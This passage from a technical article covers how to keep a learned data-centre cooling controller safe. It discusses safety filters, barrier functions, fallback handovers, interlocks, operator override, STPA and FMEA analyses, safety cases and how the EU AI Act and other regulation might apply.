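Suppose the model predicts 33 °C and the limit is 32 °C. Each degree added to the supply air warms the hall by 1 °C, and each extra kilogram of air per second cools it by 0.5 °C. The smallest correction lowers the supply air by 0.8 °C and adds 0.4 kg of air per second, which together cool the hall by 1 °C. Which correction is smallest depends on the units. If engineers measured airflow in grams per second, the filter would make almost the whole correction by cooling the supply air. Engineers therefore have to decide how large a change in airflow counts as equal to a 1 °C change in supply temperature.

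The filter's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model, and a straight-line model can be badly wrong. Air flowing at 10 kg a second and carrying away 100 kW warms by about 10 °C. A straight line fitted at that point predicts a rise of 15 °C at 5 kg a second, but the real rise is 20 °C. A filter that relied on this line would approve a fan speed that left the hall 5 °C too hot.

*Shielding* suits on/off decisions, such as stopping a chiller. Engineers work out in advance which actions could lead to a state with no safe way out, and the shield blocks or replaces those actions. The conventional rules that choose how many chillers BCOOLER runs do much the same job, though Luo and colleagues do not call them a shield.

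A *control barrier function* limits how quickly the plant may approach a limit. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit, and the filter accepts only commands that satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining margin that the plant may use in one step. With a single temperature $T$ and a limit of 32 °C, $h$ is simply $32-T$. The table applies this to the hall with 1 MW of servers and 5,000 cubic metres of air, with steps of one minute and $\eta=0.2$. It counts only the heat that the air absorbs.

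| Hall temperature | Margin $h$ | Largest rise allowed in the next minute | Least cooling required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 5 °C | 1.0 °C | 900 kW |
| 29.5 °C | 2.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 950 kW |
| 31 °C | 1 °C | 0.2 °C | 980 kW |
| 32 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C | 1,000 kW |

If the model is exact and the plant can always deliver the required cooling, the hall never passes 32 °C. Both assumptions can fail. If a broken pump leaves only 950 kW of cooling, no command satisfies the filter's condition when the hall is above 29.5 °C, and the hall will overheat unless someone reduces the heat load. If the fans take two minutes to respond, a filter that assumes an immediate response will act too late. If the sensor reads 1 °C low, the filter will let the hall reach 33 °C. Engineers can allow for sensor error by lowering the limit by the largest error they expect, but the extra cooling uses energy all year.

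Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, distinguish methods that guarantee hard limits from those that only encourage a controller to respect them. They put shielding, safety layers, projection (moving a command to the nearest permitted one) and Lyapunov methods in the first group, and reward penalties and barrier functions in the second. Barrier functions fall in the second group because the review's classification covers methods that use them to shape training. The barrier condition above is stronger only because a filter enforces it on every command. Su and colleagues also warn that a limit that holds in theory may fail in a real system that differs from its model.

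### What safe-learning studies have measured

Most results for these methods in data-centre cooling come from simulation. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed ones. Its experiments added a filter to a controller that learned while it ran a simulated hall. The controller first learned to imitate a conventional one from old records. It then set the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes, and the filter corrected any command that would take the hall above 32 °C. The filter's model was a heat balance fitted to records of safe operation.

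The table gives the results of simulations that used a real record of how busy 4,000 servers were. A violation is a control period in which the hall was above the limit.

| Controller (all simulated) | Total power | Violations | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 kW | not given | not given |
| Learned, with a penalty for overheating | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.5 °C |
| Learned, with the physics filter | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.7 °C |
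| The same, assuming the steepest past rise in load | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.3 °C |

The strictest filter removed more than 99% of the violations and used only about 3% more power than the penalty alone. This small increase suggests that most of the energy saving did not depend on taking risks with temperature. The filter was not a guarantee, since 18 violations remained. Its forecast of the steepest rise in load was based on four days of records, so a sharper rise on the fifth day could still cause a violation. The count also uses only the temperature at the end of each period, so it would miss a hall that overheated for five minutes and recovered before the period ended.

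The savings over the conventional controller are less convincing. That controller adjusted only the temperature of the supply air, while the learned one also adjusted the airflow. In an earlier experiment, the learned controller cut the computing equipment's power use by more than 20% by supplying colder air, which let the servers' fans slow down. These savings therefore depend heavily on the simulated fans and on a simple baseline. In a more detailed simulation of 299 servers, the filtered controller saved 14% compared with PID control, and an unrestricted one saved about 15%.

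Wang and colleagues also tested whether the filter could use a neural network as its model. When they trained the network only on safe records, it predicted unsafe temperatures poorly. It became accurate to within 0.5 °C only after training on random actions that had overheated the simulated hall, which no operator would allow in a real one. The heat balance was accurate to within 0.9 °C using safe records alone. These results are a strong reason to build the filter from physics, since a filter that learns from the same records as the controller is likely to miss the same dangers.

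*Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) recommends the same arrangement, with a thermodynamic model as the safety layer. But a physical model also goes out of date when staff add servers or move racks. *Phyllis* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to adapt a learned controller quickly to a changing data centre without letting the data centre overheat.

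Another approach uses a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of how far the plant is from where it should be. The controller may take only actions that don't increase this measure. *Toward Model-Assisted Safe Reinforcement Learning for Data Center Cooling Control* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to cooling. Finding a suitable function is hard for a plant with dozens of temperatures and flows, and a poor choice can forbid useful actions or require cooling that the plant doesn't have.

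Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, compare the learned controller with a trusted one instead of with a fixed limit. Their condition, which must hold at every step $k$, is

$$J_k\le(1+\lambda)\,J_k^{\dagger}+k\,b$$

$J_k$ is the total cost so far under the learned controller, and $J_k^{\dagger}$ is what the trusted controller would have incurred in the same circumstances. The cost could be degrees above a target temperature, added up over time. The parameters $\lambda$ and $b$ set how much worse the learned controller may be. Nobody can observe what the trusted controller would have done to the plant, so the algorithm calculates a safe distance between the two controllers' commands and corrects any learned command that exceeds it. If the learned controller stays close to the trusted one for a while, it can deviate further later.

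This is attractive because operators already know how their rules behave. But the guarantee has two weaknesses for cooling. It limits a running total, so it can permit a short, severe peak. With $b=0.5$ and no cost under the trusted controller, 11 steps without cost would allow a cost of 6 in the twelfth. The proof also assumes that the effects of small changes in a command stay within a known bound. A chiller that trips when the flow falls slightly below its minimum breaks that assumption.

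Yang and colleagues use cooling only as a motivating example. Their method never broke its condition in their experiments, but those experiments concerned carbon-aware computing and did not measure violations or energy use in a data hall.

Zhan and colleagues report 2,000 hours without a violation, although their design has a weaker formal basis because its reward only penalises heat. Staying close to the old controller's actions may have mattered more than the penalty. Nobody has published a comparable field trial of the filters described here, so it is unclear how much they would add in normal operation. They should help most in rare conditions that Zhan and colleagues' trial probably did not include.

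### Checks that do not share the controller's mistakes

A check on site is most useful when it uses different software and sensors from the controller. Suppose a filter misses one bad command in 100 and the building management system misses one in 50. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same command once in 5,000. If half of the filter's mistakes come from a sensor that both read, both miss about one in 200, so the second check catches only about half of the filter's mistakes.

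A check that alters commands should also report the change. If BCOOLER outputs 47 °F but the building management system sends 45 °F, the networks must be trained on the 45 °F setting. Otherwise they will learn to associate the plant's response with a setting the plant never received.

The site also needs to detect when the controller stops communicating. If the controller makes one decision every five minutes, waiting for two missed commands takes ten minutes. Engineers can instead have the controller send a short signal every few seconds and have the site switch to its own rules when the signal stops. Google's "constant communication" may work like this. The signal shows only that the link and the software are running, so it would not reveal a controller that keeps sending bad settings on time.

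### Taking over while recovery is still possible

The *simplex architecture* combines a simple controller that engineers trust with a higher-performing one that they do not fully trust. A third component monitors the plant and selects which controller runs it. This component must switch to the trusted controller early enough for it to keep the plant within its limits.

Wang and colleagues simulated a version that switched only after the hall had become too hot, and then set the coldest air and the highest airflow. It had about 360 violations in 50 days, a quarter of which exceeded the limit by more than 7.6 °C, compared with 5 violations for the physics filter. This is evidence against switching late, especially with 15 minutes between decisions, but not against a simplex design that switches early.

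How early depends on a time budget:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{handover}}+t_{\text{response}}\le\frac{\text{temperature margin}}{\text{rate of warming}}$$

A hall that is 5 °C below its temperature limit and warming by 2 °C a minute will reach the limit in 150 seconds. Before then, something has to detect the problem, the trusted controller has to take over, and the equipment has to deliver more cooling. A learned controller that acts every five minutes might not take a single reading in that time. If the trouble starts at a random moment in its cycle, the average wait for the next reading is 150 seconds, which leaves no time to respond.

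A separate monitor can do much better. Suppose it reads the temperature every 10 seconds and waits for three bad readings, which takes up to 30 seconds. The handover takes 10 seconds, and the fans and valves take another 60 to have an effect. The hall warms by 3.3 °C in those 100 seconds, so the monitor must start to react by 28.7 °C to keep it below 32 °C. If the learned controller normally runs the hall at 28 °C to save energy, ordinary temperature variation will keep triggering the handover. Operators then have to choose between running the hall cooler, installing faster equipment and accepting frequent handovers.

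The budget also limits what the trusted controller can use. The hall would warm by 12 °C while a chiller took six minutes to start, so the first response has to come from fans, pumps and valves that are already running, or from stored cold water. An AI rack that warms by 22 °C a minute without coolant uses up a 5 °C margin in 14 seconds, so either a local pump control has to restore the flow or a protective device has to cut the rack's power.

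### Interlocks and the last line of defence

An interlock works independently of any controller, including a learned one. A flow switch can stop a chiller when its water is moving too slowly, and a pressure switch can stop a compressor before it is damaged. An interlock built as a simple electrical circuit can keep working when the control software has failed.

However, many interlocks protect the machine, not the servers. An interlock that stops a chiller also removes its cooling, and in Sydney protective devices kept the last five chillers from restarting when the hall needed cooling most. Engineers therefore have to trace how each interlock affects the rest of the plant, and should keep the learned controller well away from the conditions that trigger it. If a chiller trips below a flow of 20 litres a second, a constraint at 20 leaves no room for a sensor error or a brief dip. A limit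 at 24 would leave some room but require more pumping.

Wang and colleagues suggest a last defence that adds cooling. Many halls have a spare cooling unit in case another fails. A monitor that checked the temperature about every second could start the spare when the hall was close to its limit and direct its cold air into the hot zone. With a good filter, the spare would seldom run this way and would use very little energy. They did not test the idea. It would need a special duct, and it would work only if the spare had power and cold water, which a plant-wide failure might cut off.

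If cooling cannot recover, the remaining option is to reduce the heat by pausing computing jobs or switching off servers. Customers lose some service, but an orderly shutdown is better than letting hot servers switch themselves off at random.

### Smooth handovers

The fallback controller takes over the plant in whatever state the learned controller left it. Suppose the learned controller has stopped a chiller to save energy, and a limit prevents the chiller from being restarted for two hours. The fallback controller cannot use that chiller during those two hours, even if its rules require it. Operators may have relied on the same rules for ten years, but only in a plant that those rules were already controlling.

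Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the learned controller close to familiar settings. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) proposes small, auditable changes to the cooling plant of the Frontier supercomputer, based on a year of records. A more direct method is to simulate a handover to the fallback from each state that the learned controller visits. If the fallback cannot recover from a state, engineers can add a constraint that keeps the controller out of it. This defines a safe state as one from which the fallback can recover in simulation, so the method depends on the simulator modelling the fallback's response accurately.

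The fallback can make its changes gradually to avoid jolting the plant. In the earlier example, it could lower the water setpoint from 9 °C to 7 °C at 0.2 °C a minute, which would take ten minutes. This is probably what Google means by a "smooth" transfer. It may be too slow in an emergency, because after 150 seconds the setpoint would have fallen only to 8.5 °C. Engineers can partly resolve this conflict by letting the fallback speed up the fans immediately, which adds cooling quickly, while it adjusts the pumps and water temperature at a rate the chillers can tolerate.

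A fallback PID loop needs particular care because its integral term keeps adding up the error even when the loop is not in control. If the water stays 2 °C above the fallback's setpoint for an hour, the integral reaches 120 degree-minutes. With a gain of 0.5 percentage points per degree-minute, the loop would open a valve by an extra 60 points the moment it took over. Control engineers prevent this by continuously adjusting the integral so that the waiting loop's output matches the current valve command. When the loop takes over, the valve starts from its present position and responds only to errors from that point on.

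Control can also switch repeatedly between the learned controller and the fallback. The fallback cools the hall, then the learned controller resumes, warms it again and triggers another handover. BCOOLER prevents this after a manual switch-off, because a person has to decide that the learned controller is ready to return. An automatic system needs at least a waiting time and a wider margin for switching back than for switching off.

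### Keeping operators able to take over

Google's operators could leave AI control at any time, and their commands took priority over the controller's. Such overrides are valuable for slow or strange behaviour that no automatic check was built to recognise, but they are a poor defence against fast warming. A hall warming by 2 °C a minute would become 20 °C hotter in the ten minutes or so that an operator needs to deal with an alarm. Automatic protection therefore has to handle the first few minutes, and the operator can then decide what to do.

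Operators also have to judge when to intervene. In surveys that Zhang and colleagues cite, the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. An operator who distrusts the controller may switch it off over an unusual but correct setting, and every needless handover carries some risk. Too much trust may lead an operator to intervene too late. A written rule helps with both problems, for example "switch to the fallback if two supply sensors differ by more than 2 °C and the hall is warming".

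Operators lose the skill to run the plant by hand if a learned controller runs it for months. The rule-based fallback can deteriorate too, because nobody notices a stuck valve or an outdated setpoint if the rules never run. The BCOOLER trials avoided much of this by accident, because they alternated daily between the learned controller and the rules, so both the rules and the handover were used regularly.

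A permanent installation could do the same less often. If a learned controller saves 13% and the fallback runs one day in 30, the saving falls to about 12.6%. That is a small loss in return for a monthly test of the sensors, rules and staff that the site would rely on in an emergency.

Operators should start with drills on a mild day with every machine working, then gradually add harder conditions. They could hand over from the learned controller's most economical settings on a warm afternoon, with one chiller out of service. They could also practise without the main control screens, since operators in Tokyo had to check and reset equipment one machine at a time. Because drills carry risks, the plan should set a temperature at which staff stop the exercise. Staff should also time each step. If the handover takes four minutes in practice but must finish within two and a half, the site needs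 more margin or faster equipment before it can rely on the fallback.

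## Safety analysis, standards and law

Limits, fallback controllers and drills cost money, so an operator has to decide when there are enough of them, and may also have to convince an insurer, a customer or a regulator. Engineers usually start by searching systematically for ways the plant could cause harm, then show what prevents each one.

### One command, two analyses

In the invented incident, the controller's first command raised the chilled-water setpoint from 7 to 10 °C. Engineers could have checked that command in advance by either of two methods, which would have given quite different results.

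In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers go through the plant component by component. They list how each one can fail, what would follow and what would limit the damage. For this command, part of the list might be:

| Component | Failure | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water temperature sensor | Reads 2 °C low | Water is 2 °C warmer than intended | Second sensor in the same pipe |
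| Learned model | Outputs 30 °C | Chillers almost stop cooling | Fixed limit on commands |
| Link to the site | Loses the command | Water stays at 7 °C and energy is wasted | Alarm for missed commands |
| Chiller | Trips | The other chiller has to carry the load | Automatic restart |

This list would justify buying a second sensor and setting a limit on commands. But in the incident the sensor was accurate, the link worked and 10 °C was a permitted value, so no row describes what went wrong at 14:00.

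The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that this is a general weakness of methods that examine components separately. Such methods assume that accidents start with a failed component and that components behave the same alone as together. In one counterexample, from the Washington state car ferries, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries moved the parked cars, the devices disabled them as designed, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

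Their alternative, *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), starts from commands instead of components. Engineers define the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the plant, identify unsafe commands, and then work out how each could come about. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types of hazardous command: one that is needed but not given, one that is unsafe when given, one that comes too early or too late, and one that stops too soon or lasts too long. In Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, each entry also names the controller, the context and the hazard. Applied to the setpoint increase, this gives:

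| Type | Unsafe command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | The learned controller raises the setpoint to 10 °C at full load | After a trip, the water gets too warm for the chillers to restart |
| Not given | The learned controller keeps the setpoint at 7 °C after one of two chillers trips | The other chiller trips from overload |
| Too early | The learned controller raises the setpoint just before a planned generator test | The test stops the chillers while the water is already warm |
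| Held too long | The building management system keeps the setpoint at 10 °C after losing contact with the learned controller, and the load rises | The same lockout as in the first row |

The first row describes the incident, and engineers can turn it into a constraint. The water must still be cool enough when the chillers are ready to restart:

$$T_{\text{set}}+\frac{Q}{C}\,t_{\text{restart}}\le T_{\text{lockout}}$$

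Here $Q$ is the heat load and $C$ is the heat capacity of the water. In the invented hall, the water warms by 8.6 °C during the six-minute restart and the lockout temperature is 17 °C, so the setpoint must not exceed 8.4 °C. At half the load, the limit would be 12.7 °C. The same setpoint can be safe on a quiet night but unsafe at full load, so a single fixed limit would either waste energy at low load or risk a lockout at high load.

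The second row shows that withholding the command can also be dangerous. Suppose two chillers can each remove 600 kW, and the pumps move 40 kg of water a second, which leaves the chillers at 7 °C and returns at 13 °C. If one chiller trips, the other has to remove the full 1 MW to keep the water at 7 °C. Raising the setpoint to 9.4 °C immediately cuts the remaining chiller's load to 600 kW. If the setpoint then keeps rising with the water temperature, the water warms by about 0.6 °C a minute, compared with 1.4 °C with both chillers off. A rule that forbade raising the setpoint in an emergency would block this response.

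The other two rows concern information that the learned controller or the site may lack. A controller like BCOOLER has no input for the maintenance calendar, so it cannot account for the generator test. In the last row, the link fails after the increase. The FMEA table covered only a link failure before the increase, when the worst effect was wasted energy.

A careful FMEA team might have found the lockout by following the chiller trip further, and FMEA is still the better method for deciding which parts need spares. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving the results. STPA also doesn't show how likely each scenario is, and the work grows quickly. BCOOLER's 12 settings would need 48 entries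 to cover the four types of unsafe control action, even without considering different contexts. Because the incident took two commands, analysts would also need to consider the 66 possible pairs of settings.

### Arguing that the plant is safe enough

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For the invented hall, the main claim might be that the learned controller will cause overheating no more than once in 20 years. Supporting claims could be that engineers have identified the dangerous commands, that a limiter separate from the model blocks them, and that the fallback controller can recover from every state the limiter allows. The evidence might be the STPA tables, tests of the limiter with random commands in place of the model's, and timed drills.

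Writing the safety argument down exposes its assumptions, such as how long the chillers take to restart. If a contractor replaced them with chillers that needed nine minutes, the highest safe setpoint at full load would fall from 8.4 to 4.1 °C. The argument would then no longer hold even at the original setpoint of 7 °C, without any change to the learned controller.

If the controller gives $\lambda$ dangerous commands a year and the limiter misses a fraction $p$ of them, the hall overheats $\lambda p$ times a year. With one dangerous command a year, a limiter that misses 5% of them meets the target of one overheating in 20 years. But field trials provide little evidence that the rate is that low. Zhan and colleagues' trial ran for 2,000 hours without a visible breach, which rules out only rates above about 13 a year, even assuming that every dangerous command would have caused a visible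 breach. At 13 a year, the same limiter would let the hall overheat about every 18 months.

### Functional safety and neural networks

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for equipment of this kind. It covers *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a control or protective system responding correctly to its inputs. Engineers first decide how much a protective function must reduce a risk, then choose one of four safety integrity levels. At level 1, the function may fail 1 to 10% of the times the plant needs it, and at level 4 no more than 0.01%. A limiter that failed 5% of the times it was needed would fall within level 1. These percentages apply to protection needed at most once a year. For protection needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and those limits would apply if a learned controller repeatedly triggered its limiter.

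The failure rate covers random failures of electronic parts, whose frequency engineers can estimate. The standard also covers software faults, which are *systematic*, meaning that the same inputs produce the same error every time, in every copy. It deals with these mainly by requiring engineers to write down what the function must do, trace each requirement through the design to a test, and assess every later change.

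A neural network fits this process poorly. An engineer can trace the limit of 8.4 °C from the hazard to one line of code and a handful of tests, but no single weight in BCOOLER's networks corresponds to a requirement. Daily retraining would also require engineers to assess a change to the safety function every day.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers three ways of combining the two technologies:

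- AI works inside a safety function, as when a learned detector decides when to switch to the fallback controller.
- A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls, as when a fixed limiter checks BCOOLER's commands.
- Engineers use AI to design a safety function, for example to search for the conditions that a limiter must handle.

Most learned cooling controllers would belong in the second group. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow it. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers the same three arrangements and includes specific material on machine learning and on how security threats affect safety. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of applications, closed on 11 April 2026.

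### Advice from governments

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and the guidance's definition explicitly includes building management systems. The guidance is voluntary.

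The agencies warn that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. They list a higher risk of cascading failure, because AI can couple actions more tightly, as well as drifting models and operators who lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They advise operators to:

- check first whether an established technology would meet the need
- limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop"
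- set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control
- test on non-production systems first, including real hardware
- require suppliers to let the operator switch AI features off.

They also write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings.

The advice on human involvement is hard to apply literally. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and Google moved to direct control partly because approving recommendations took too much effort. The agencies allow for active systems but warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, and they suggest safety thresholds and independent sensors that trigger human intervention. For cooling, a person could approve the permitted range of settings and any change to that range, and let the controller choose settings within it.

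They also prefer network designs in which the site sends data out and nothing outside has lasting access to the site. A cloud-based controller needs a route in to send setpoints, so an on-site controller would fit this advice better.

Data-centre industry guidance on AI control is harder to find. Until more is published, operators will have to adapt general advice like this and write the details into their contracts with suppliers.

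### Whether the EU AI Act covers a cooling controller

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A cooling controller could count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is used as one in running critical digital infrastructure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the definition of a safety component, which is now a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation are not safety components unless their failure "would endanger health and safety". That exception does not mention property, so it is unclear whether it covers a controller that could ruin servers without hurting anyone. The regulation's introductory text favours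 the reading that it does, since it refers to risks to "persons or property".

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which predate the amendment, take a narrow view of critical infrastructure. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and systems that only optimise efficiency or cost are outside the category. Assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Data-centre and cloud services are on the list of relevant services, but only where a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity. An AI fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, and software that predicts network load is not. The section on digital infrastructure has no example about cooling, so the following table is an interpretation:

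| Learned controller | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saves energy behind independent limits and interlocks | Not high-risk | Other equipment protects the plant |
| Saves energy, but a bad setting could cause fire or injury | Arguably high-risk | Its failure endangers people |
| Also detects dangerous faults and starts emergency cooling | Probably high-risk | It has a protective purpose |
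| Any of these at an operator not designated as critical | Not high-risk by this route | The draft covers only critical entities |

Most energy-saving controllers probably belong in the first row, though an example from the product rules shows how that could change. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission would treat software that improves combustion efficiency in a household gas appliance as a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, because a failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. A cooling failure in a data centre usually ends in an outage, because overheated servers normally switch themselves off. An outage could still hurt people indirectly, for instance if a hospital lost its records, but the draft guidelines require a direct link between the system and the harm.

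If a manufacturer builds the controller into a chiller, machinery rules may apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the July amendment removed machinery from the products whose safety components must meet all the high-risk rules. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By that October, only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply had been published. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

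Controllers already in use may be exempt for longer. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Act will not cover critical-infrastructure systems in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, and that public authorities have a separate deadline. Letting the controller run more equipment would plausibly count as such a change, but it is less clear whether daily retraining would.

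### Reporting a cooling failure

An operator may have to report a cooling failure regardless of the controller's status under the AI Act. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires data-centre and cloud providers to report significant incidents. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report, including the likely root cause, about a month later. Overheating that interrupts a service can count as an incident, even if no attack caused it. White & Case note that lawmakers are still negotiating changes to the directive.

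In the UK, rules from 2018 cover cloud providers, and a government bill introduced in November 2025 proposed similar duties for larger data centres. US duties depend more on the industry affected. For example, a futures exchange must promptly tell its regulator about a trading halt, so in a case like CME's that duty falls on the exchange, not the company that runs the cooling.

These duties would give regulators some information that the public lacks, but a report could still omit the learned controller's role. A near miss that did not interrupt service would usually fall below the reporting threshold.

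### Whether safety can stay separate from learning

Many engineers would say that existing rules are enough as long as nobody relies on the learned part for safety. Conventional limits, interlocks and a tested fallback controller protect the plant, so the worst the model can do is waste energy. The second arrangement in TR 5469 takes this approach, and the Commission's attention to backups gives operators a reason to adopt it. It also avoids the problem of certifying a neural network, because engineers need to certify only the simple parts around it.

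The opposing view is that this separation holds in the design documents but not in the operating plant. The controller sets the water temperature and chooses which chillers run, so it determines how much time the protective equipment has when something else fails. It may also share sensors with that equipment. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar dependence in an aircraft, where a battery malfunction shut down the unit powering the ventilation system that should have removed the resulting smoke. The two safeguards in Tokyo failed together for a similar reason.

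Both views can be right about different plants, and engineers can test which one fits theirs. In a simulator, they can replace the learned model with a program that searches for the most harmful sequence of permitted commands, and add ordinary faults such as a voltage dip. If the limits and the fallback controller keep the hall cool every time, that is good evidence that safety does not depend on the model, provided the simulator is accurate. The invented hall would fail this test because its limits allowed 10 °C water and slow pumps together. Its operators were in effect using the learned controller as a safety system, even if they never called it one, because they relied on it to avoid that combination.
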